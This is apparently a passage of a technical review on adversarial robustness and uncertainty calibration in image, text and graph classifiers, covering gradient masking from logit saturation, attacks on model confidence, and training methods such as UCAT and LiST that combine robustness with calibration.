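In practice, a little of the gradient may remain. Near zero, 32-bit numbers are much closer together, so software that stores the rival's probability separately can still represent 2 in a billion. That probability rounds to zero only when the scaled lead exceeds about 100. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports both cases in a small network that recognises filled-in bubbles on ballots. For 500 empty bubbles, the wrong class had an average probability of about $10^{-21}$, and the gradient was never zero at the first PGD step. For 500 filled ones, that probability and every gradient were zero.

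Many attacks on text don't use gradients. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, first deletes each word in turn to see how much the confidence falls, then starts with the words that matter most. Suppose deleting a word cuts the predicted class's logit lead over the other class from 2 to 1.8. At a temperature of 1, the confidence falls from 88% to 86%. At 0.1, it rounds to exactly 1 both times, so the word looks irrelevant. Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the same classifier with and without extreme overconfidence. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

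### False robustness in a film-review classifier

In their main experiment, Raina and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa to label Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. It classified 89.0% of unaltered reviews correctly. They changed only the temperature to make one version extremely overconfident and another extremely underconfident.

Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues found it in models trained with Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), an adversarial training method that divides each training gradient by its length. Adding this normalisation to ordinary training also made models overconfident. This is probably because normalised steps don't shrink as the fit improves, so they keep pushing the logits apart.

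The attacker can either recalibrate the model, by choosing the temperature that minimises average cross-entropy on labelled reviews, or search for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. Either way, the attacker alters reviews until they fool the rescaled model, then submits them to the original. They fool the original too, because the two models give every review the same label.

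The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | Average confidence, clean reviews | Original attack | After recalibration | After temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% | – |
| Overconfident | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Underconfident | 50.00007% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 17.8% |
| Normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% | – |
| DDi | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 18.9% |

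Recalibration failed on the underconfident model because the fitting procedure hardly changed the temperature, leaving the average confidence at 50.00004%. The direct search worked.

Extreme underconfidence had little effect here but a larger one on AGNews, a set of news articles in four classes. Accuracy under TextFooler was 31.6% for the ordinary model, 59.2% for the underconfident one and 84.8% for the overconfident one.

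Both countermeasures require access to the logits, because an attacker who sees only rounded confidences cannot recover the differences that rounding has removed. Reusing altered reviews that fooled the ordinary model did not help much either, since DDi still classified 52.5% of them correctly. A tester who relied on such a transfer attack would have missed the problem.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, deliberately use this effect to defend against attackers who can only query a model for its scores. They multiply the logits by a random factor, so a change in confidence may have nothing to do with the attacker's change to the image. They report up to 80% better robustness against Square, a query-based attack that is also part of AutoAttack. But the scaling does not change the labels, and they acknowledge that the defence does not stop attacks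 that use only labels. A white-box attacker can also leave out the scaling.

### A higher temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also looked for a benefit that an attacker could not undo. They divided the logits by a high temperature during training, then removed the division. At a temperature of 200, one logit must exceed another by 400 for the scaled gap to be 2, so training pushes the logits far apart. They hoped an attack would then have to move the logits further to change the label.

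This also makes the finished model extremely overconfident, so its robustness has to be measured after recalibration. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6% before recalibration and 26.8% after. A recalibrated model trained the same way at a temperature of 1 scored 18.8%, so only 8 points of the apparent 38-point gain were real. Clean accuracy fell by one point.

Even the remaining 8 points are uncertain, because results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The gain also depends on the data. On AGNews, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%, but raised it from 32.3% to 38.3% when the model was trained on about a tenth of the articles. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.5% to 11.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.7%.

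Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, benchmarked defences for text classifiers, including high-temperature training. With DeBERTa on the same film reviews, a training temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%, a far larger gain than from any form of adversarial training they tested. But they do not describe recalibrating the model before the attack. A gain as large as this mostly disappeared when Raina and colleagues recalibrated, so much of the 38-point gain may be false too.

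Both papers tested models built for classification. Raina and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to larger generative language models.

### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers working on images had met this problem earlier. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, describes a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient vanished for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective. The paper also proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits:

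$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Here $z_y$ is the true class's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 20, 10 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.5, and multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change it. The formula needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues adapted it to attack their two-class ballot readers.

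Adversarially trained networks can have this problem too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found gradient masking in one such network, and the masking was hard to detect without rescaling the logits.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how much to rescale. The attacker divides the logits by their own top-two gap and multiplies them by a number $t$, so the new gap is $t$. If $t$ is too large, $1-p$ is tiny and rounding destroys the gradient. If it is too small, the factor that multiplies the gradient is itself tiny. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to

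$$\frac{t}{1+e^t},$$

which is largest at $t \approx 1.28$. A gap of 20 therefore calls for a temperature of about 15.6. Unlike recalibration, which uses one temperature for the whole dataset, this method sets a new one for each image at each step. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues found it stronger than the usual losses, including DLR.

Despite these warnings, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, reported very high robustness from temperature alone. They trained a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

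| Training temperature | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 50 | 94.9% | 93.0% | 36.1% |

An accuracy of 93.0% would be almost 20 points above the best model on RobustBench, but the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced it to 36.1%. Even 36.1% is probably too high, because the same attack left the ordinary network with 19.2% accuracy, whereas PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

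Xuan and colleagues attacked the network at a temperature of 1, which they believed would avoid weakening the gradients. But training at a high temperature had already made the raw logits large. Rounding could also explain the sudden jump between temperatures of 10 and 30. If training produces a logit lead of about 5 after dividing by the temperature, the raw lead is 50 at a training temperature of 10 and 150 at 30. The rival class's probability rounds to zero at a lead of roughly 100, which only the lead of 150 exceeds.

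Their explanation for the robustness is instead that the wrong classes are equally far from the image, so an untargeted attack has no clear direction. They concede that the network does not resist targeted attacks. Rounding would also explain why targeted attacks work, because the loss for the target class is very large when the network is confident in the true class, so its gradient does not vanish.

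### Why a calibration figure is not enough

A robustness figure should have a calibration figure beside it, because extreme overconfidence or underconfidence can misdirect an attack. But the expected calibration error can fail to reveal this problem. The ordinary film-review model had an accuracy of 89.0% and an average confidence of 97.1%, so its calibration error was at least 8%, compared with about 11% for the extremely overconfident version. Their calibration errors therefore differed by at most three points, although their measured robustness differed by more than 36 points.

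Raina and colleagues report much larger calibration errors, of 48.8% and 51.3%, but these are inconsistent with the accuracies and confidences they report. For the ordinary model, those figures imply a calibration error of at most about 14%.

The ballot readers are an even clearer case. One network classified 99.98% of bubbles correctly with confidence that rounded to 1, so it was almost perfectly calibrated. Yet the gradient was zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles tested. Saturation hides the attack, because confidence is so close to its limit that changes no longer register, and a very accurate model can be saturated without being miscalibrated. A tester should therefore also report how often the gradient is zero, repeat the attack at several temperatures, and judge robustness by the lowest accuracy.

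Very flat predictions need the same check. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, can mask gradients and inflate measured robustness. Ordinary uncertainty is not enough to cause rounding problems. If a Bayesian network gives the true class 55%, an attacker can still easily measure changes in its output. The underconfident film-review model was far more extreme, with an average confidence only 0.0000007 above one half, or about twelve times the gap between adjacent 32-bit numbers there.

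Rescaling also needs more care with a Bayesian network than with a single network, because it can change the label that the averaged probabilities give. Suppose three sampled networks give the true class logit leads of 2, 2 and −6 over its only rival. Their average probability for the true class is 0.59, so the model classifies the image correctly. If the attacker divides every logit by 10, the average falls to 0.48, and the rescaled model misclassifies the unaltered image. An attack that stopped at the first wrong label would stop immediately, without having fooled the original model. The attacker can use the rescaled networks to find a direction, but has to check every result against the original average.

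## Attacks on confidence against adversarially trained models

An attacker can make a model's confidence useless without changing any of its answers or its accuracy. A system that abstains on uncertain inputs may then reject its correct answers and accept its mistakes. Adversarial training is meant to protect labels, but it also limits these attacks to some extent. However, adversarially trained models are usually underconfident even before an attack, and this seems to be much of the reason their confidence stays steady under one.

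### Reversing the order of confidence

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that grants loans only where its model is most confident of repayment. To bankrupt the lender, an attacker would make the model confident of repayment by applicants who will default. If the attack doesn't change the model's accuracy, monitoring accuracy won't detect it.

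The attack lowers the confidence of correct answers and raises the confidence of wrong ones. It takes a single FGSM-style step on the predicted class's probability. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves the step size and repeats, up to 15 times.

The attack was tested on an EfficientNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ (about 1.3/255) and white-box access. Accuracy stayed at 77.67%, but almost all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong. The error rate, averaged over every possible share of images answered, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. The worst possible ordering for a model with this accuracy, with every mistake ranked above every correct answer, would give 55.8%.

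The attacker has to know the true labels, which is a serious limitation. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could get labels from another accurate model, or could favour one kind of answer whether or not it is correct, for example by raising the confidence of every approval and lowering that of every refusal.

They also attacked an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, a method that trains on attacked images mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, its average error rate rose to 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary network. At 0.005, the protection had disappeared, with error rates of 57.0% for the AdvProp network and 55.3% for the ordinary one. They concluded that adversarial training gave no significant robustness, but a single model trained mainly for another purpose is weak evidence for that.

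### Four calibration attacks

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes four attacks on confidence that keep the predicted label. The table shows their effect on a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The attacker could only query the model for its scores, and the typical underconfidence attack took about 43 queries per image.

| Attack | What it does | Needs true labels? | Average confidence | Calibration error |
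|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Underconfidence | Shrinks the predicted class's lead over the runner-up | No | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Overconfidence | Pushes the predicted class's probability towards 1 | No | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers confidence in correct answers, raises it in wrong ones | Yes | 50.2% | 60.6% |
| Random confidence | Moves each confidence towards a random value | No | 51.4% | 55.8% |

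The overconfidence attack adds little calibration error because the model is usually right, so high confidence is usually justified. The attack would add more calibration error to a less accurate model.

An attacker's gain depends on who uses the model's confidence. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a hospital where doctors check a model's uncertain diagnoses. Raising the uncertainty of every scan gives the doctors unnecessary work. Lowering uncertainty can let errors through. For example, police using a crowd-counting system might trust a count that bad light has made far too low. Random confidences look more plausible than extreme ones, so people may take longer to notice an attack that produces them.

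Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. For images that the ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence, the attack needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. This is partly because raising confidence that is already high takes a larger change in the logits. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% means narrowing the gap between the two logits from 2.2 to 1.4, while going from 90% to 99% means widening it to 4.6.

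These attacks can also be hard to detect. One detector, SpectralDefense, had an AUC of 1.00 on ordinary query-based attacks on CIFAR-100 images, but only 0.71 on underconfidence attacks and 0.52 on overconfidence attacks. Its AUC on white-box overconfidence attacks, however, was 0.94.

### How far the attacker can move the entropy

All these attacks move an input's uncertainty up or down. In their 2024 study of adversarial training, which they later revised, Ledda and colleagues therefore measure how far it can move. The uncertainty span is the range of entropy that an attacker can reach within the perturbation budget:

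$$\mathrm{US}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} H\big(f(x+\delta)\big) - \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} H\big(f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Suppose a two-class network gives an image's label a probability of 0.9, and the attacker can move this probability anywhere between 0.7 and 0.98. The entropy of the prediction can then range from 0.098 to 0.611 nats, a span of 0.513.

The attack finds the lower end by running PGD to make the currently predicted class as probable as possible, and the upper end by pushing the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. The second step doesn't require the label to stay the same. PGD may also miss the true extremes, so the measured span is a lower bound on the real one.

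The usual calibration error does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. Ledda and colleagues therefore drop the absolute value:

$$\text{s-ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\big(\mathrm{ob}(B_s) - \mathrm{ex}(B_s)\big).$$

A positive value means underconfidence. Their printed formula reverses the subtraction, but their text and results use this sign. Apart from rounding within bins, the sum is accuracy minus average confidence, so errors in opposite directions can cancel and a signed error of zero does not guarantee good calibration.

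### Why adversarial training might produce doubt

Ledda and colleagues prove a theorem about classifiers with two classes, A and B. They assume unlimited data, so the only remaining uncertainty is in the labels. They also assume that training has reached an equilibrium, at which fixing one weakness would create another.

Let $z$ be the true probability that an input belongs to A, and $\alpha$ the probability that the network gives it. Ordinary training minimises the expected cross-entropy, which is lowest at $\alpha = z$. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the true class by $\beta$. The loss becomes

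$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$. One can rewrite this as

$$\alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)\big(z - \tfrac12\big),$$

so adversarial training pulls the prediction towards one half. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network outputs 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573.

The theorem establishes only that entropy on clean inputs is at least as high after adversarial training as after ordinary training. Ledda and colleagues argue informally that the span of entropy values an attacker can reach should be narrower. With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, so an attacker who can't change the label can't reach the maximum. Because entropy starts higher, an attacker also has to lower it further to reach a given value.

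The first of these arguments gives only weak protection. In the example, the attacker can lower A's probability from 0.74 to 0.54. The label stays the same, but the entropy rises to 0.690, almost the maximum of 0.693.

The derivation also treats $\beta$ as fixed, although adversarial training is supposed to reduce it. It assumes the attacker can move the probability equally far in both directions, which is impossible when the probability is near 1. For an image that certainly belongs to A, the loss is lowest at $\alpha = 1$, but the formula gives $\alpha = 1-\beta$. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are fairly unambiguous, so the theorem at best partly explains underconfidence on them.

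### Twenty-three robust models under attack

The experiments covered 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models from RobustBench, with 8,000 test images from each dataset. The attacks used 150 PGD steps within $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows a selection. The maximum possible entropy is 2.30 nats for CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for ImageNet, so entropy spans are not directly comparable between the two datasets.

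| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span | Signed error, clean | After overconfidence attack | After underconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.555 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
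| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | 1.797 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

On clean images, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident, and the other two had signed errors of −0.01. The ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 is right 85.7% of the time, but its signed error of 0.39 implies an average confidence of about 47%. An attack designed to make it overconfident raises that only to about 57%. Under the same attack, 14 of the 23 models did not become overconfident on average.

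A model based on differential equations has the narrowest CIFAR-10 span, 0.149. Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable because such models are known to mask their gradients. Ledda and colleagues did not try the transfer attacks that might get round the masking.

The study has no ordinary network for comparison, so it does not measure how much adversarial training narrows the span. Obadinma and colleagues provide a rough comparison. Their maximum miscalibration attack raised the calibration error of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 5.2% to 60.6%. Three RobustBench models for CIFAR-100 started between 13.7% and 19.0% and ended between 20.9% and 24.8%. These models used different architectures and were less accurate, but their error rose much less. A ResNet-50 that Obadinma and colleagues trained adversarially went from 3.5% to 43.1%.

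### Steady because it is doubtful

A network can have a narrow span even if its uncertainty is useless. For example, a network that gave every class the same probability for every image would have a span of zero.

Changing the temperature can produce this effect gradually. Suppose an attacker can move a two-class network's logit lead between 1 and 4. The entropy then ranges from 0.58 to 0.09, a span of 0.49. If the defender divides the logits by 10, the span shrinks to 0.02, although the attacker can still move the original logits just as far. Lowering the temperature to correct an underconfident model could widen the span again.

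The results suggest that, in practice, the span reflects flat predictions at least as much as resistance to attack. Across the 14 CIFAR-10 models that remain after excluding the unreliable one, a narrow span has a rank correlation of about 0.84 with underconfidence on clean images but only about 0.44 with robust accuracy. The ResNet-18 has the narrowest span despite being among the least robust of these models, and the much more robust WideResNet-28-10 in the table has the widest. The sample is small, however, and some of the models come from the same research groups.

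Robustness to misclassification therefore helps keep a model's uncertainty stable under attack, but leaves the model underconfident. That may be acceptable where false alarms do little harm. It does not suit the hospital in the earlier example, because a model that is always underconfident sends doctors unnecessary work even when nobody attacks it. Obadinma and colleagues judge the three leaderboard models they tested unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration.

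### Other attacks and unfamiliar images

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from a larger comparison, between 71 robust models from RobustBench and an ordinary counterpart trained for each architecture. The robust models were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, but not always better calibrated on clean images.

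Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust models' confidence still helped to identify errors. Under the Square attack, which was not used to train the robust models, robust and ordinary networks were about equally good at flagging the attacked images they misclassified. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models overfit to the attacks used in training. They tested only attacks meant to change labels, so their results do not show how these models respond when the attacker targets confidence.

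Ledda and colleagues did target confidence in a test that mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from ten CIFAR-100 classes the models had not learned. The attack lowered the entropy of the models' predictions on the unfamiliar images. For five of the six models, the AUC for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, the WideResNet-28-10 with the widest span, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, far below chance. Ledda and colleagues conclude that the attack breaks undefended models completely but not robust ones, although it comes close to breaking this WideResNet.

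### Epistemic uncertainty

The RobustBench models are deterministic, so they provide no measure of epistemic uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues tested only the models' entropy, which they treat as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from randomness in the data. The results on epistemic uncertainty, which are not encouraging, come from networks without adversarial training.

Galil and El-Yaniv used the variance across ten dropout passes to rank a MobileNet's answers on ImageNet. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, a direct attack on the variance raised the average error rate from 12.0% to 45.3%. An attack on the confidence of a single pass with dropout off, which requires no sampling, raised it to 62.4%.

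In 2023, Ledda and colleagues attacked dropout networks and ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255, they cut the variance to around $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout and $10^{-6}$ for ensembles, without lowering accuracy. They called ensembles the least robust method. Galil and El-Yaniv had found that ensembles were more robust than single networks in both white-box and black-box tests, but they measured the ranking of answers instead of the variance.

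Adversarial training might help here too, but the sampled networks can agree even when their average prediction is flat. Running both confidence attacks on an adversarially trained Bayesian network such as Adv-BNN would directly test whether adversarial training helps. Ledda and colleagues suggest this kind of work as a next step.

### Calibration attacks on graphs

Confidence attacks also work outside images. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked graph neural networks, which classify each node of a network using its own features and those of its neighbours. In a bank's transaction graph, for example, the nodes are accounts and the links are payments. A fraudster could pay both honest and fraudulent accounts to lower the model's confidence in "fraud" from 99% to 60%, perhaps too low for the bank to act automatically.

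The attacker has white-box access but may only add or remove links at the target node. Links are either present or absent, so the attack cannot take small steps, and a single change may flip the label. Dang and colleagues therefore give less weight to changes that they estimate would flip it. They also push the probabilities of all classes towards equality, because shrinking only the gap between the top two can leave confidence near one half.

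The table shows the calibration error before and after the underconfidence attack for two calibration methods. DCGC adjusts link weights so that informative links count more.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling | DCGC |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.5% → 8.9% | 4.7% → 2.8% |
| CoraML | 1.6% → 6.9% | 1.8% → 3.0% |
| PubMed | 5.5% → 13.5% | 5.5% → 6.5% |
| Citeseer | 4.7% → 10.0% | 5.4% → 5.8% |

The increases are much smaller than for the CIFAR-100 images, and the attack has little effect on DCGC. DCGC's error even falls on Cora, presumably because the model was overconfident there before the attack.

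Dang and colleagues also claim to prove that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. This is right for underconfidence attacks, because if every confidence falls to $1/K$ with $K$ classes, the calibration error is the accuracy minus $1/K$. But their formula for overconfidence attacks gives an error of 0.9 for a ten-class model that is always right and fully confident, although such a model is perfectly calibrated. If every answer has 100% confidence, the calibration error is the share of wrong answers, so it falls as accuracy rises.

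None of these graph networks had adversarial training, so the experiments leave open whether it would steady their confidence as it does for images.

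## Training for robustness and calibration together

Adversarial training usually leaves a network underconfident, and correcting this with temperature scaling may make the network easier to attack. Several recent methods instead build calibration into training, or adjust the output for an expected attack. Their results are hard to compare because some evaluations used attacks that targeted only the label, and some measured calibration only on clean images.

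### UCAT: matching evidence on clean and attacked images

CLIP is a vision-language model that turns images and captions into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and picks the one most similar to the photograph. This "zero-shot" method needs no training on the classes, but it is very easy to attack. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 lowered CLIP's accuracy and the entropy of its predictions on most of 16 datasets. On those datasets, a system that abstains when entropy is high would accept attacked images more readily than clean ones.

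Their method, uncertainty-calibrated adversarial fine-tuning (UCAT), treats CLIP's outputs as evidence. If $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and the caption for class $k$, the evidence for that class is

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\Big(\frac{s_k + 1}{0.07}\Big).$$

These values define a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. Dividing each $\alpha_k$ by their sum $\alpha_0$ gives the predicted probabilities, while $\alpha_0$ measures the total evidence. For example, (8, 2) and (80, 20) both give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the second has ten times as much evidence. Lu and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty as $C/(\alpha_0 + C)$, where $C$ is the number of classes, which gives 0.17 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

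Training uses PGD to turn each image $x$ into an attacked version $x'$, then adjusts the image encoder to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x') + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x'))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big).$$

The first term pulls the attacked image towards the correct caption. The second keeps the attacked image's Dirichlet distribution close to the clean image's, in both total evidence and relative class probabilities.

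Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny ImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets.

| Fine-tuning loss | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| The same, plus matching class probabilities | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| The same, plus matching Dirichlets in the opposite KL order | 36.7% | 24.4% |
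| UCAT | 54.2% | 30.6% |

UCAT added ten points of clean accuracy over cross-entropy alone, but only two points of robust accuracy. An earlier method, TGA-ZSR, was almost exactly as robust as UCAT (30.5%), with 49.9% clean accuracy. UCAT also did badly on images unlike those CLIP handles well. On satellite photographs, its robust accuracy was 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for cross-entropy alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's outputs on such images are poor even without an attack, so they contain little worth preserving.

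The perturbation budget of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. When Lu and colleagues doubled it to 2/255 for both training and testing, robust accuracy fell to 20.7% and clean accuracy to 45.2%. They also used a reduced version of AutoAttack that omits its black-box attack.

Under AutoAttack at 2/255, UCAT had a lower average calibration error on attacked images than the other fine-tuned models, although this result appears only in a plot. Its entropy was also more consistently higher for attacked images than for clean ones, as expected. But all the attacks aimed to change the label. An attacker who went on to lower the entropy, as PGD+ does, might well undo the improvement.

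The epistemic scores need particular caution. With similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the formula gives evidence of about 116 million and 57 million, so the epistemic uncertainty is practically zero. To get usable scores, Lu and colleagues use a smoother function and a different temperature from the one they use for the expected entropy. The reported scores therefore don't come directly from the Dirichlet distributions matched during training.

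*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) does include uncertainty in the training attack. Its method, EV-AT, also predicts a Dirichlet distribution, but its PGD attack looks for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the parameters $\alpha_k$, and training penalises that change. If no logarithm can move by more than $\rho$, no class probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{2\rho}$, which is about 1.22 for $\rho = 0.1$. This isn't guaranteed in practice, because PGD may miss the largest change.

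Sournac and colleagues also compared existing adversarial training methods under the same conditions. Several improved robust accuracy but made uncertainty worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. EV-AT balanced the two better on CIFAR-10, measured on both clean and attacked images. The test attack, AutoAttack, targets only the label, so training attacked the uncertainty more directly than the test did.

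### LiST: a limit on how fast the output can change

A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its outputs never change by more than $L$ times the change in its input:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 .$$

This gives a certificate from a single pass through the network. If the predicted class leads every other class by at least $M$ logits, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

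can change the label. The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because an attacker can lower one logit and raise another at the same time. With $L = 10$ and a lead of 2, the radius is 0.141, or 36/255, a common test budget for such networks.

One can enforce the limit by building the network from layers with known constants, because the product of these constants bounds the constant of the whole network. Orthogonal layers, for example, do not stretch their inputs. But a low limit prevents the network from separating similar images by a wide margin, so its confidence stays low. In *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a network with $L = 1$ was 63% accurate on CIFAR-10, but its average confidence was only about 40%.

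Temperature scaling restores confidence but leaves accuracy at 63%. It does not change the certified radius, because $M$ and $L$ grow by the same factor. Training with a looser limit lets the network learn finer distinctions, and accuracy was 87% at $L = 32$.

Lipschitz scaling training (LiST) uses calibration to choose the limit. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature $T$ that best calibrates the network on held-out images, then updates

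$$L \leftarrow L/T .$$

If the network is overconfident and needs a temperature of 1.25, a limit of 40 becomes 32. If it is underconfident, $T$ is below 1 and the limit rises. Once $L$ settles, LiST fixes it and returns the held-out images to the training set. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same limit, about 35.

Chiron and colleagues prove that $T = 1$ for some limit $L$. They argue that $T$ is below 1 when $L$ is very small and above 1 when $L$ is very large, so it must equal 1 somewhere in between. The proof assumes that the trained network changes smoothly with $L$, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

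The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The calibration error is for clean images.

| | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | Certified, $\ell_2$ 0.141 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.3% | – |
| PGD training | 87.0% | 7.7% | 61.9% | – |
| Fixed $L = 4$ | 78.2% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| Fixed $L = 32$ | 86.7% | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
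| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

The offset subtracts 3 from the true class's logit during training, so the network has to learn a larger margin between that logit and the others. This makes the network more robust and keeps it well calibrated, but lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points.

PGD training is a stronger competitor to LiST than the calibration column suggests. It matches LiST's clean accuracy and beats its robust accuracy by almost 19 points. Its 7.7% calibration error would probably be lower with temperature scaling, which Chiron and colleagues deliberately did not apply to any of the baselines. LiST's clearest advantage over PGD training is therefore the certificate.

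LiST's advantage over a fixed limit is also uncertain. In a separate comparison, Chiron and colleagues report that LiST with the same final limit had a calibration error of 1.3% and a certified accuracy of 25.8%, below the 30.8% for $L = 32$.

They did not measure calibration under attack or try an attack on confidence. The Lipschitz constant limits such attacks, since a perturbation of length $r$ can change one logit's lead over another by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,r$. With $L = 35$ and $r = 0.5$, this bound is about 25, which is enough in principle to turn near-certainty into doubt or the reverse. With $L = 1$ it is only 0.7, so tight control of confidence again comes with severe underconfidence.

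LiST takes about 2,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, or 15 hours on one graphics card. The PGD baseline used 200 passes, although each of those requires more computation. LiST's accuracy is also limited on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, its calibration error was 1.6%, but its clean accuracy was 57.3% and its certified accuracy was 10.4%.

### A certificate for calibration itself

Certifying each predicted label does not limit the calibration error over a set of predictions. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) measured how much an attacker can raise this error without changing any labels. On ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, the worst of their four attacks raised an ordinary network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. For an adversarially trained network, the error rose from 9.0%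 to 13.5%. An attack that increased the adversarially trained network's confidence reduced its calibration error to 0.9%, as expected if the network was underconfident to begin with.

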